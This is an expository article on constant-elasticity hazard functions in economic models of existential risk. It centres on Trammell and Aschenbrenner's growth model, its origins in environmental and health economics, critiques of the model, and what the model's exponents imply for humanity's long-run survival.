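# Constant-elasticity hazard functions in models of existential risk

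## Hazard rates, elasticities and the origin of the assumption

A constant-elasticity hazard function is a formula that economists use to model existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or suffers an equally total and lasting collapse of welfare. The formula makes the yearly chance of such a catastrophe a power function of some broad measure of society, such as its consumption, its technology or its spending on safety. A 1% rise in that measure then changes the chance of catastrophe by the same percentage in a poor society as in a rich one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the formula in *Existential Risk and Growth* to study whether faster technological progress makes humanity more or less likely to survive. The answer depends largely on how fast the yearly chance of catastrophe can fall as society grows richer, which the formula determines.

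### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate, δ, is the probability per unit of time of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The survival probability, the chance that no catastrophe ever happens, equals e^(−X).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt a present-day hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. If the rate stays constant, the hazard adds up to 0.1 over a century, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5%. This is slightly below 10%, the sum of the annual rates, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. At the same rate, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is about one in 22,000.

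A hazard rate that stays above some fixed positive level, however low, adds up to infinity over time and drives the survival probability to zero. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard rate falls fast enough for its total over time, X, to be finite. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 1% a year, X is 0.1 and the chance of surviving forever is 90.5%, the same as the chance of surviving one century at a constant 0.1%. A slower decline can leave X infinite. If the rate starts at 0.1% but falls to half that level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving a million years but no chance of surviving forever.

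"Survival" here means that humanity does not destroy itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural dangers such as asteroids out of the hazard rate, citing an estimate that their annual probability of causing extinction is below one in 870,000. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability, which matters for power functions because they have no upper bound. A rate of 2 a year means an 86% chance of catastrophe within the year.

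### What a constant elasticity commits the modeller to

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Take the technology level A, which in these models is the most consumption that society could produce at a given time. The elasticity of the hazard rate in technology is the slope of log δ plotted against log A. If that slope is the same number α everywhere, then

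log δ = log δ̄ + α log A,

and undoing the logarithms gives

δ = δ̄ A^α,

where the constant δ̄ is the hazard rate at A = 1. The step works in both directions, so anyone who assumes a constant elasticity has assumed a power function, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If α is 1, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard rate. If α is 2 the hazard rate quadruples, and if α is one half it rises by 41%.

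Most functions do not have constant elasticity. For example, a hazard rate might have a fixed part of 0.05% a year that technology does not affect, plus 0.01% for each unit of A. Its elasticity is about 0.17 at A = 1, 0.5 at A = 5 and 0.95 at A = 95. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan measures safety knowledge so that each equal addition to the stock cuts the hazard rate by the same proportion. Under constant elasticity, the same cuts would require equal *percentage* additions, so each addition would have to be larger than the last.

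With several variables the powers multiply. The main function in Trammell and Aschenbrenner is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

where x is the consumption share, the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Society gives up the rest, 1 − x, for safety. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Giving up a tenth of possible consumption then multiplies the hazard rate by 0.9², a cut of 19%, and the cut is 19% with the technology of 1950 and with technology a thousand times more productive. That is a strong claim, and it is easy to miss in so short a formula.

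Constant elasticity allows the hazard rate to change over time, and the rate generally does change when its variables change. If α is 1, technology grows by 2% a year and the consumption share stays constant, the hazard rate also grows by 2% a year and doubles about every 35 years. If the hazard rate were instead constant, the chance of survival would decay exponentially, as Sandberg (2017) shows in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. The nearest familiar comparison to a changing hazard rate is human ageing. Under the Gompertz–Makeham law, which Sandberg also discusses, a person's risk of death is a constant plus a part that rises exponentially with age.

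Constant-elasticity hazard functions can also be confused with power-law distributions, because both plot as straight lines on logarithmic axes. A power law for wars relates the number of wars to their death tolls, so its horizontal axis is the size of the event. A constant-elasticity hazard function relates the rate of a single kind of event, the end of civilisation, to the state of society, which is on the horizontal axis. Wars could follow a perfect power law by size in every century even if the rate of the worst ones did not follow a power law in technology, or did not depend on technology at all.

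### From pollution to extinction

The function comes from environmental economics. Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) presents a model in which pollution first rises and then falls as income per person grows. *The Green Solow model*, by Brock and Taylor, describes her power function as relating emissions per unit of output to the share of productive inputs that society does not devote to abatement. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe their hazard function as closely analogous to hers, with x in place of her abatement variable. Their function gives the hazard rate, which is the probability of something that has never happened, instead of pollution, which instruments record every year in many countries.

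The assumption also has a source in health economics. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) tried to explain why Americans devote a growing share of their income to health. They modelled mortality, excluding accidents and homicides, as a negative power of health inputs, with a separate exponent for each age group. They noted in a footnote that this lets mortality fall to zero, given enough spending or technical progress, but did not consider it a serious concern because life expectancy in their simulations reaches only about 81 by 2050. This reasoning does not carry over to models of existential risk, where the survival probability depends on the hazard rate over all future time, and so the result is determined by the far end of the curve, which Hall and Jones's simulations never reached.

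Charles Jones then brought the idea into growth theory in *Life and Growth* (2010), a draft of an article published in 2016. In its main model, people die one at a time, and the part of mortality that society can reduce equals life-saving goods per person raised to a negative power. A simpler model in the paper makes the death rate proportional to the rate of economic growth. Jones says this death rate can be interpreted as applying either to separate deaths or to a single disaster that strikes everyone.

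Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, took the second reading and rebuilt the main model around it. His hazard function is

δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−η),

where C is total consumption and H is safety spending, the total output of goods and services that lower the hazard rate. (Aschenbrenner's own symbol for η is β, which in the later work stands for the elasticity in the consumption share.) He departed from Jones in two ways. Consumption now adds to the danger, since it brings carbon emissions, more powerful AI and riskier biotechnology. And totals replace amounts per person, because the chance that an engineered virus escapes depends on how much hazardous biotechnology exists and not on how much there is per head. It follows that an economy can grow more dangerous, or less, merely by getting bigger with its priorities unchanged. The sign of ε − η determines which.

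*Existential Risk and Growth* went through many versions. Aschenbrenner (2020) kept the framework in which society directs its research towards consumption or safety. By the time of Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, society instead chose how much consumption to sacrifice for safety. The December 2024 version has the function of A and x given above, and a second that also includes the speed of technological change raised to a power ζ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A further version followed in January 2026.

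Other work has not always kept the constant-elasticity form. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates the hazard function of consumption and safety goods, but its numerical work uses two functions that rise more slowly. In one, the hazard rate is linear in the logarithm of consumption, and in the other it cannot exceed a fixed ceiling.

### Convenience

Why has the power function been so popular? Much of the answer is that it makes the algebra short. It needs one exponent per variable and one constant, and it turns products into sums when the modeller works with growth rates:

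growth rate of δ = α × growth rate of A + β × growth rate of x.

With α = 1 and β = 2, if technology grows by 2% a year and the consumption share shrinks by 1.5% a year, the hazard rate falls by 1% a year (2% − 3%). Whenever the variables grow or shrink at steady rates, so does the hazard rate, which makes it easy to see whether cumulative risk is finite. Aschenbrenner uses this property for a benchmark in which fixed fractions of workers and scientists work on safety. In the long run, the hazard rate grows at ε − η times the growth rate of the whole economy. If η is larger than ε, the hazard rate shrinks exponentially and the probability of survival is positive. If the two are equal, the hazard rate settles at a positive constant, and if ε is larger, it grows without bound. The probability of survival is zero in both of these cases.

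The power form also keeps optimisation simple. The derivative of a power function is another power function, so when Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate how much consumption a planner would give up, they can write the best x as an explicit formula in the technology level and the value of civilisation's future. Other parts of these growth models are also power functions. In both Jones and Aschenbrenner, for instance, the flow of new ideas is a power function of the number of scientists and the stock of existing ideas. A hazard function of another form would generally prevent the steady growth paths that economists build such models to find.

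Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the model with A and x as illustrative, and say they explore the function with the speed of change mainly for its simplicity and its similarity to the first. They do defend the range of their exponents. They want α above zero because they accept that technology has raised the danger in the past. They want β above α so that a society with better technology can lower the hazard rate without consuming less than before; otherwise only consumption falling to zero would prevent a catastrophe. They want β above 1 so that safety efforts have diminishing returns. These requirements are sensible, but they concern the direction and curvature of the function, and many functions other than power functions would also meet them.

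### Utility curvature

The value of extra consumption also has a constant elasticity. Utility curvature, γ, measures how fast this value falls as people grow richer. A 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of one further unit by about γ%. At γ = 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat as a central estimate from macroeconomics, doubling consumption cuts the value of a further unit to 35% of what it was.

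When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With γ = 2 and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's choice of units, the utility of consumption C is 1 − 1/C, which is 0.5 at a consumption level of 2, 0.9 at 10 and 0.99 at 100, and never reaches 1. More consumption soon adds almost nothing to a given day, while an extra day of life still adds a whole day's utility. Jones compares the extra consumption to having sushi for breakfast when one already has it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. The value of a year of life therefore rises faster than consumption, and people become willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety as they grow richer. The level of utility matters as well as its slope, because these models set the utility of death at zero. Without the constant that Hall and Jones add to the utility of the living, a γ above 1 would make every life worse than death.

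### The open question

Precedent and simple algebra are reasons to use a constant-elasticity function, but they are not evidence that extinction risk follows one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose a value for β using an outside estimate of what safety spending could achieve, and they note that this "tells us nothing" about whether a constant elasticity is reasonable in general. They are right, because such an estimate gives at best the slope of the curve near its present position, and any smooth curve has a slope there. The assumption is that the slope is the same everywhere, including for societies hundreds of times richer than today's that give up nearly all of their possible consumption for safety. Does anything in how catastrophes happen, or in the record of smaller dangers, give us reason to expect that? If the slope changes, how much of what these models imply about survival still holds?

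## Choosing what the hazard rate depends on

Economists have mostly used two constant-elasticity hazard functions, and they contain different variables. The older one comes from Aschenbrenner's 2019 paper:

δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−η).

Here C is total consumption and H is the output of safety goods, which for Aschenbrenner include pollution control, nuclear non-proliferation treaties and laboratory containment. In his simulation, he sets ε to 0.4 and η to 0.3 for illustration. With these values, doubling consumption alone raises the hazard rate by 32%, doubling safety output alone lowers it by 19%, and doubling both raises it by 7%. Technology affects the hazard rate only through C and H, by making workers in one sector or the other more productive.

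The newer function is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

where A is the most that society could consume and x is the share it does consume, so that C = Ax. The factor δ̄A^α is the hazard rate of a society that gives up nothing for safety, and x^β is the proportion of that hazard left after the sacrifice. The sacrifice, 1 − x, covers more than H does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include bans on risky methods of production, which cost consumption without buying any safety goods, as well as spending on services such as pandemic detection.

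### Rewriting one function as the other

Since x = C/A, the newer function can also take the form

δ = δ̄ A^α (C/A)^β = δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β.

With α = 1 and β = 2, this is δ̄C²/A. The function is the same as before, but technology is now in the denominator. Whether technology raises or lowers the risk in this model depends on what stays constant. Suppose that A is 10 and society consumes half of it, so C is 5. If A doubles and society still consumes half, the hazard rate doubles. If A doubles and C stays at 5, x falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the hazard rate halves. The elasticity of risk in technology is therefore 1 at a constant consumption share and −1 at a constant level of consumption, so a reader who finds this elasticity in a paper needs to know what was held constant.

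A similar substitution makes the two functions comparable. Suppose that society turns everything it does not consume into safety goods, one for one, so that H = A(1 − x). Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this in an appendix. Aschenbrenner's function then becomes

δ = δ̄ A^(ε−η) x^ε (1 − x)^(−η).

When x is close to zero, the last factor is close to 1, and the remaining factors form the newer function with α = ε − η and β = ε. The two forms are therefore nearly the same for a very rich and very cautious society. However, Aschenbrenner's illustrative ε of 0.4 would make β 0.4, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner require β to be above 1.

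### A society that spends nothing on safety

In the older function, H^(−η) grows without limit as H approaches zero, so a society with no safety output faces an infinite hazard rate at any positive level of consumption. In the newer function, such a society has x = 1 and a finite hazard rate of δ̄A^α.

Historical evidence supports the finite answer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Thomas Moynihan's argument that 300 years ago people had essentially no concept of a man-made existential catastrophe. Apparently nobody then tried to prevent one, yet humanity survived. A defender of the older function could count quarantines and fire brigades as part of H, but H would then include much that people paid for with no thought of human survival, and its past level would be very hard to estimate.

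The two functions also give different results for cuts to present-day spending. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably far too low as a measure of what society gives up, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work that people undertake mainly to prevent smaller disasters. But if the estimate were right and the world cut this spending to $1 million, the hazard rate would roughly quadruple with η = 0.3. In the newer function with β = 2, even a cut to zero would raise the hazard rate by only about 0.0003%, because $100 million is such a small part of the $72.5 trillion the world consumes in a year. I doubt that many people who work on these risks would accept either number.

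The first dollar of safety spending also has an infinite benefit in the older function, so a planner always spends something, but a finite benefit in the newer one, so a planner spends nothing until society reaches a certain level of wealth. In the newer function, the hazard rate rises only while the planner spends nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this fits badly with the last century, when risk and safety efforts have arguably grown together. They offer a variant where the hazard rate at x = 1 is finite but the first sacrifices are extremely effective. With their illustrative numbers, giving up 1% of possible consumption cuts the hazard rate by about 7%, compared with 2% in the original. The variant no longer has a constant elasticity in x, though it behaves like the original when x is small.

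### Units and scales

The exponents of a power function do not depend on units. Measuring A in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides every value of A by 1,000 and multiplies δ̄ by 1,000^α, but leaves α unchanged.

Redefining the technology scale can change the elasticity even though the hazard rate in each year stays the same. Suppose again that the hazard rate is 0.05% a year plus 0.01% for each unit of technology, so its elasticity rises as technology advances. If the economist adds 5 to every reading on the technology scale, the hazard rate is 0.01% times the new reading, which is a power function with an elasticity of exactly 1. If the economist then takes the square root of every new reading, the elasticity becomes 2.

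This works for any hazard rate f(T) that always rises with a technology index T. Pick any positive α and define

A = (f(T)/δ̄)^(1/α).

If "technology" means only how advanced a society is, on no particular scale, then assuming a constant elasticity, δ = δ̄A^α, adds nothing to the assumption that the hazard rate increases with technology. Every increasing function has this form on some scale, for any positive α.

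Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model that uses technology in this loose sense and doesn't specify an elasticity. The hazard rate can be any positive, continuous function of the technology level. They show that moving faster along a given path of technology never raises cumulative risk. This result holds whatever scale is used to measure technology, because it depends only on the hazard rate in each state of the world and the time society spends there.

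The constant-elasticity assumption becomes a substantive claim when they define A as possible consumption, because squaring A or adding 5 to it would then violate C = Ax. A constant α now means that, for a given x, every doubling of possible consumption multiplies the hazard rate by the same factor. Consumption also appears in the utility function, so transforming its scale to make the hazard function's elasticity constant would also change the utility function's curvature, which economists estimate from people's behavior. The scale of the consumption share x was never arbitrary, because x is a fraction with a natural zero and maximum.

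Even so, consumption can be measured in different ways, and the choice affects α. People in 1900 could not buy antibiotics at any price, and statisticians who compare consumption across a century have to decide how much such goods are worth. Suppose the hazard rate has grown by 2% a year at a constant x. If possible consumption has also grown by 2% a year, α is 1. If valuing new goods more highly raises that growth rate to 3%, α is two thirds. A model calibrated with one measure of consumption should not use an exponent estimated with another.

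### Totals or amounts per head

Aschenbrenner uses totals because climate change depends on total emissions and a nuclear winter on the total number of weapons. To see what this implies, write N for population, c for consumption per head and h for safety output per head. His function becomes

δ = δ̄ N^(ε−η) c^ε h^(−η).

The exponent ε − η is the scale effect, the percentage change in the hazard rate when consumption and safety output both grow by 1%. Aschenbrenner calls it the "fragility of the world". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that if it is positive, larger economies pose greater annual risks, all else equal. In Aschenbrenner's simulation it is 0.1, so population growth of 1% a year raises the hazard rate by about a tenth over a century, even if consumption and safety output per person stay constant.

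Earlier economists left this effect out. Aschenbrenner cites Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who assume a fixed set of possible catastrophes, each of which society can avert by giving up a constant fraction of its consumption. This implies a scale effect of exactly zero, and he sees no reason to expect such a precise balance. He suspects the effect is positive, because danger seems to have grown over the past century while the share of output spent on safety does not seem to have fallen, but he could not find good data on safety spending.

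His examples make a good case for using total consumption but a weaker one for using total safety output. Some safeguards protect everyone at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which cuts the risk from biological experiments by the same proportion however many are under way. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. And if safety means supervising everyone who could misuse a technology, the relevant quantity may be safety output per person. The choice matters a good deal, as the table shows for ε = 0.4 and η = 0.3, with c and h constant.

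| Consumption | Safety output | Exponent on population | Effect of doubling the population on the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | ε − η | +7% |
| Total | Per head | ε | +32% |
| Per head | Total | −η | −19% |
| Per head | Per head | 0 | None |

None of these rows quite fits a danger that comes from individuals. If any person with enough money and equipment could start a catastrophe, the hazard rate would be proportional to the number of people and to some power of what each can afford. It would still be a power function, but population would need its own exponent.

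The newer function contains no population term. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their planner's preferences allow two readings. Either population is constant, so totals and amounts per person differ only by a constant factor, or population grows and people value consumption per person. Because the same A and x enter the hazard function, the hazard rate also depends on amounts per person under the second reading, and the scale effect of population disappears.

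### Production or knowledge

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to Aschenbrenner's choice of consumption as the variable. He argues against the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, and he considers Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for that claim. He points out that the people who think risk is high are mostly worried about rogue AI and sophisticated bioterrorism. These dangers grow with advances in machine learning and in the ability to make and distribute biological materials. Consumption has little to do with them, although it does drive climate change.

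An obvious repair is to replace consumption and safety goods in the formula with the stocks of ideas used to produce them. Thorstad replies that ideas are an input to production in Aschenbrenner's model, so results proved for outputs need not hold for them. He is right, as the model's equations show. In the original model, moving workers from consumer goods to safety goods lowers the hazard rate at once. After the repair, that move would have no effect on the rate. Because the model's stocks of ideas never shrink, society could lower the hazard rate only by having scientists add to the stock of safety ideas faster than the stock of consumption ideas grew.

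Thorstad also doubts that safety research reliably makes the world safer, and gives asteroids as an example. No amount of extra labour can remove the danger with today's technology, because full protection would require a way to deflect large asteroids. Yet some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose deflection research, because the same methods would have mining and military uses that are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

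There are still reasons to make the hazard rate depend on production. A weapon design harms nobody until someone builds the weapon, and a civilisation could know how to make a dangerous AI system without ever making one. The formula with C and H can also account for the purpose of extra spending. If the world spent ten times as much on electricity, but four fifths of the money went on capturing carbon, climate risk need not rise, because the carbon capture would count as H.

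This defence is weakest where a few people can do the damage cheaply. An engineered pathogen has to escape only once, so whether anyone can make it may matter more than the size of the biotechnology industry. Total consumption is also a crude measure of dangerous production. A haircut and a batch of synthetic DNA count equally if they cost the same, so ε is an average over today's mix of goods and would change if people switched to safer ones. Nuclear weapons fit neither variable well, because they are not consumer goods and governments build them out of fear of their rivals, which may not fade as people grow richer.

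Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe their later model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They have a good case on the choice of variable, because technology now enters the hazard function directly, with a positive exponent, and they prove their results for technology itself. They also extend the main results to a wide class of hazard functions, including some in which new technology lowers the hazard rate at a constant consumption share.

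But their A is possible consumption, which is not quite what Thorstad means by technology. A method for designing pathogens could add a great deal of danger and almost nothing to what people can consume. The first year of their simulation stands for 1949, when, by their account, a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Yet with α = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the model makes 1949 only 2% more dangerous than 1948. An index that jumped with each dangerous invention would be closer to Thorstad's meaning, but an economist would have to build it from judgements about danger, and the assumed elasticity would then hold by construction.

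His doubt about safety research also remains relevant to the condition that β is larger than α, which lets a society with better technology make itself safer without consuming less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the condition fails, the speed of growth makes no difference to survival. That is a sensible reason to ignore such a world when asking whether growth should be faster, but it is not evidence that the condition holds, and examples like asteroid deflection might make one worry that it does not.

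### One kind of technology or two

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, scientists choose between ideas for consumer goods and ideas for safety goods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model has a single line of technology, in which inventions arrive in a set order and each one raises possible consumption and has some effect on the hazard rate. They accept that real societies steer their research to some extent, and they limit their results to faster movement along a given path. The model therefore covers a speed-up of all research together, but not one in which work on pathogens speeds up and work on vaccines does not.

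They give an example of how much this matters. The hazard rate is A multiplied by a protective factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of A. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster growth lowers the chance of survival here because it increases A, which raises the hazard rate, without making the protective factor shrink any faster.

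The danger seems smaller when there are two kinds of technology and a planner divides scientists well between them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that numerical estimates for their earlier model also suggest that acceleration does not raise cumulative risk. In that model, however, the acceleration comes from population growth, which supplies scientists to both fields, so society passes through roughly the same technologies in less time. The agreement between the two models is reassuring about balanced growth, but it has little bearing on a boom in one dangerous field.

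A single index has another drawback. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that technological development can lower risk by bringing technological solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to pay more for safety. With a positive α, the function δ̄A^αx^β is poorly suited to describing a solution that costs nothing, because new technology lowers the hazard rate only if people also give up a larger share of what they could consume. A modeller might expect technology to add to the danger for some decades and then to remove it at no cost, perhaps through vaccines that work against any new virus. No constant α can describe this, because α would have to change sign, so the modeller would need a separate variable for protective technology.

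## What the exponents imply for long-run survival

Whichever variables a modeller chooses, survival depends on how the hazard rate moves over time. This is easiest to see without any policy. Suppose that the hazard rate varies as A^a, where a is its overall elasticity in technology, and that technology grows at a steady rate g. The hazard rate then changes at the rate ag, so after t years it is

δ₀ e^(agt),

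where δ₀ is the rate today. If a is zero or positive, the hazard rate never falls and cumulative risk is infinite. If a is negative, the hazard rate shrinks exponentially and cumulative risk is

X = δ₀ / (|a|g).

The table starts from a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and assumes growth of 2%.

| Exponent a | Yearly change in the hazard rate | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
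| 1 | +2% | Infinite | 0 |
| 0 | None | Infinite | 0 |
| −0.02 | −0.04% | 2.5 | 8% |
| −0.2 | −0.4% | 0.25 | 78% |
| −1 | −2% | 0.05 | 95% |

With a = 1, humanity has a 73% chance of surviving one century, a 7% chance of surviving two, and about a one in 550 million chance of surviving three. When a is near zero, small differences in its value can greatly change the chance of long-run survival. An estimate of zero, give or take 0.1, would be consistent with both certain extinction and a 61% chance of surviving forever.

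The results in these examples depend largely on exponential growth. If technology instead grows as a power of time, t^k, each doubling takes longer than the last and the hazard rate varies as t^(ak). Cumulative risk is then finite only if a is negative and |a|k is greater than 1, so k has to be above 1 when a = −1 and above 5 when a = −0.2. With a = −1, growth starting at 2% a year and k = 2, cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90%. If k is 1 instead, the hazard rate halves in 50 years and falls to a third of its initial level in 100, but cumulative risk is infinite.

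If growth stops altogether, the hazard rate stays where it was, so the chance of surviving forever is zero whatever the exponent. With a = −1 and two more centuries of growth before the halt, the rate settles at about 0.002% a year, and humanity could then expect to last about another 55,000 years. With a = 1, a halt today would raise humanity's expected survival time from about 130 years to 1,000, but the chance of surviving forever would be zero with or without the halt. A reader who cares about the next thousand years may therefore rank policies differently from one who looks only at the chance of surviving forever.

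### Constant shares

The simplest policy is Aschenbrenner's benchmark of a constant share of resources for safety. With population growth written separately, the hazard rate changes in the long run at

(ε − η)(g + n),

where g is the growth of consumption per person and n is population growth. With g at 2%, n at 1% and his illustrative exponents (ε = 0.4 and η = 0.3), the hazard rate rises by 0.3% a year and catastrophe is certain. If the two exponents swap places, the hazard rate falls by 0.3% a year, and from a start of 0.1% the chance of survival is 72%. Society makes the same effort in both cases.

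Growth per person in this model depends on population growth, because ideas come from scientists and research has diminishing returns. If the number of scientists levels off, technology grows only as a power of time. An η slightly above ε would then no longer be enough for survival.

In the newer function, δ = δ̄A^αx^β, a constant consumption share x always ends in catastrophe because the hazard rate grows at αg. To prevent this, society has to give up a growing share of what it could consume. If x shrinks at a rate m, the hazard rate changes at αg − βm, so it falls only if m is greater than (α/β)g. But if m is greater than g, consumption falls too. With α = 1, β = 2 and growth of 2% a year, x has to shrink by more than 1% a year for the hazard rate to fall, and by no more than 2% a year to keep consumption from falling.

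Such a range exists only if β is greater than α, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner require it. If both exponents were 1, the hazard rate would be proportional to consumption, so society could lower the hazard rate only by consuming less.

The other two restrictions are that α is above 0, so advances in technology raise the hazard if policy stays the same, and that β is above 1, so giving up consumption for safety has diminishing returns. With β = 2, cutting consumption from 100% to 90% of what is possible removes 19% of the hazard at full consumption, but cutting it from 20% to 10% removes only 3% of that original level.

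### The planner's choice

Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a planner choose x at every moment. The planner wants the highest expected total of utility but discounts the future at a rate ρ, which is 2% a year in their simulation. A planner like this cares very little about what happens in a thousand years. Utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

in units where a consumption level of 1 makes life only just worth living. If γ is 1, utility is log C.

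Let v be the discounted value of the whole future, given that humanity has survived so far. Now suppose that the planner raises x slightly. Consumption rises by A for each unit of x, and each unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), so the gain is

A C^(−γ).

The cost is the rise in the hazard rate multiplied by what a catastrophe would destroy:

β δ̄ A^α x^(β−1) v.

At the best x, if it is below 1, the gain equals the cost. Multiplying both by x turns A C^(−γ) into C^(1−γ) and turns the cost into βδv. The condition is then

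C^(1−γ) = β δ v.

The left side is the value of a small proportional rise in consumption, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk that comes with it. Most of what the model implies about survival follows from this formula.

While technology is primitive, the left side is larger even at x = 1. People are poor enough to value extra consumption highly, the hazard rate is low, and the future is worth less than it will be later. The planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises at αg. As A grows, with γ above 1, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they become equal at some date. After that date, the planner chooses

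x = (δ̄ β A^(α+γ−1) v)^(−1/(β+γ−1)).

This is the formula one gets by substituting C = Ax and the hazard function into the condition and solving for x. As v levels off, the growth rates settle at

- −g(α+γ−1)/(β+γ−1) for the consumption share,
- g(β−α)/(β+γ−1) for consumption, and
- −g(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) for the hazard rate.

The hazard rate rises and then begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve that environmental economists use for pollution. The rate falls because safety is a luxury good in the model, so people devote a larger share of their resources to it as they become richer, even though they become no wiser or more patient.

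### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the path with α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year. They set the starting level of technology so that a year of life today is worth four years of consumption, which is close to a recent estimate for the United States. They choose δ̄ to make the present hazard rate about 0.1%.

Today, a small rise in consumption is still worth more than twice the harm it causes, so the planner gives up no consumption. The turning point comes about 25 years from now, when the hazard rate peaks at just under 0.18%. In the long run, the consumption share falls by 1.2% a year, consumption grows by 0.8% and the hazard rate falls by 0.4%. A century after the turning point, society could consume more than seven times as much as at the peak, but it uses less than a third of that capacity, so consumption has only doubled.

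Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. The hazard rate changes much more slowly than the phrase "time of perils", which Carl Sagan made famous, might suggest. It takes about a century after the peak to return to its present level, and five centuries from now it is still about a fifth of what it is today. More than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, and about two thirds comes more than a hundred years from now. These numbers give little support to the view that risk is high now and will soon be negligible.

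Another awkward result is that the simulation's planner would spend nothing on preventing catastrophes for the next quarter of a century. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies more spending, even with no special concern for distant generations. The planner waits partly because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose β = 2 for a clear illustration, although their own rough estimate is far higher.

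### Why γ has to be above 1

Rearranging the planner's condition gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv).

If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so the value of the future, v, can never exceed 1/(ρ(γ−1)), which is 100 in the simulation. Once v is close to its limit, the hazard rate falls in proportion to C^(−(γ−1)). Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate shrinks exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite.

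If γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit. The value of the future, v, grows in proportion to C^(1−γ), so the two cancel and the hazard rate settles at a positive constant. The planner has more to protect every year but also gains more from extra consumption, and so keeps accepting the same risk. At γ = 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1 while v grows in proportion to time, so the hazard rate falls as 1/t, slightly too slowly to leave a positive chance of surviving forever.

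The next table varies only γ from the simulation's parameters. The exponent a is the overall elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to technology after the planner has responded, so it can be used directly in the formula for the case without policy.

| γ | Exponent a | Consumption share, per year | Consumption, per year | Hazard rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1% | +1% | Settles at 0.5% a year |
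| 1 | 0 | −1% | +1% | Falls as 1/t |
| 1.1 | −0.05 | −1.05% | +0.95% | Falls by 0.1% a year |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | −1.2% | +0.8% | Falls by 0.4% a year |
| 2 | −0.33 | −1.33% | +0.67% | Falls by 0.67% a year |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.6% | +0.4% | Falls by 1.2% a year |

Humanity has no chance of surviving forever in the first two rows and some chance in the rest. The estimate of 1.5 comes from macroeconomics, where γ measures how people trade ordinary amounts of consumption against each other. It seems a weak basis for deciding whether humanity can last forever, especially when it is so close to the threshold.

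The exponents of the hazard function limit the effect of γ. However large γ becomes, a cannot go below −(β − α), because at that point consumption has stopped growing and all new capacity goes to safety. Similarly, a cannot go below −(γ − 1), even if β is arbitrarily large. With γ = 1.5 and growth of 2%, the planner would therefore not reduce the hazard rate by more than 1% a year in the long run, however effective safety technology is in this sense. When safety requires fewer resources, the planner uses some of the freed resources for consumption.

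The discount rate ρ does not affect these long-run growth rates, so even an impatient planner leaves humanity some chance of surviving forever. That chance is smaller because impatience raises the level of the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that the benefits of patience and wealth can be of similar size, but at their own parameters patience has a much larger effect. Halving the discount rate eventually cuts the hazard rate at each date by 43%, while a permanent doubling of technology, equivalent to 35 years of growth, cuts it by 13%. By their formula, the effects would be equal at γ = 3.

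### The power function's part in the result

In the planner's condition, β is the elasticity of the hazard rate in x. If the hazard function were not a power function, the elasticity at the chosen x would replace β, and the rest of the condition would stay the same. The link between wealth and safety therefore comes from γ. As consumption grows without limit, C^(1−γ) falls to zero, and the planner has to bring the hazard rate down with it.

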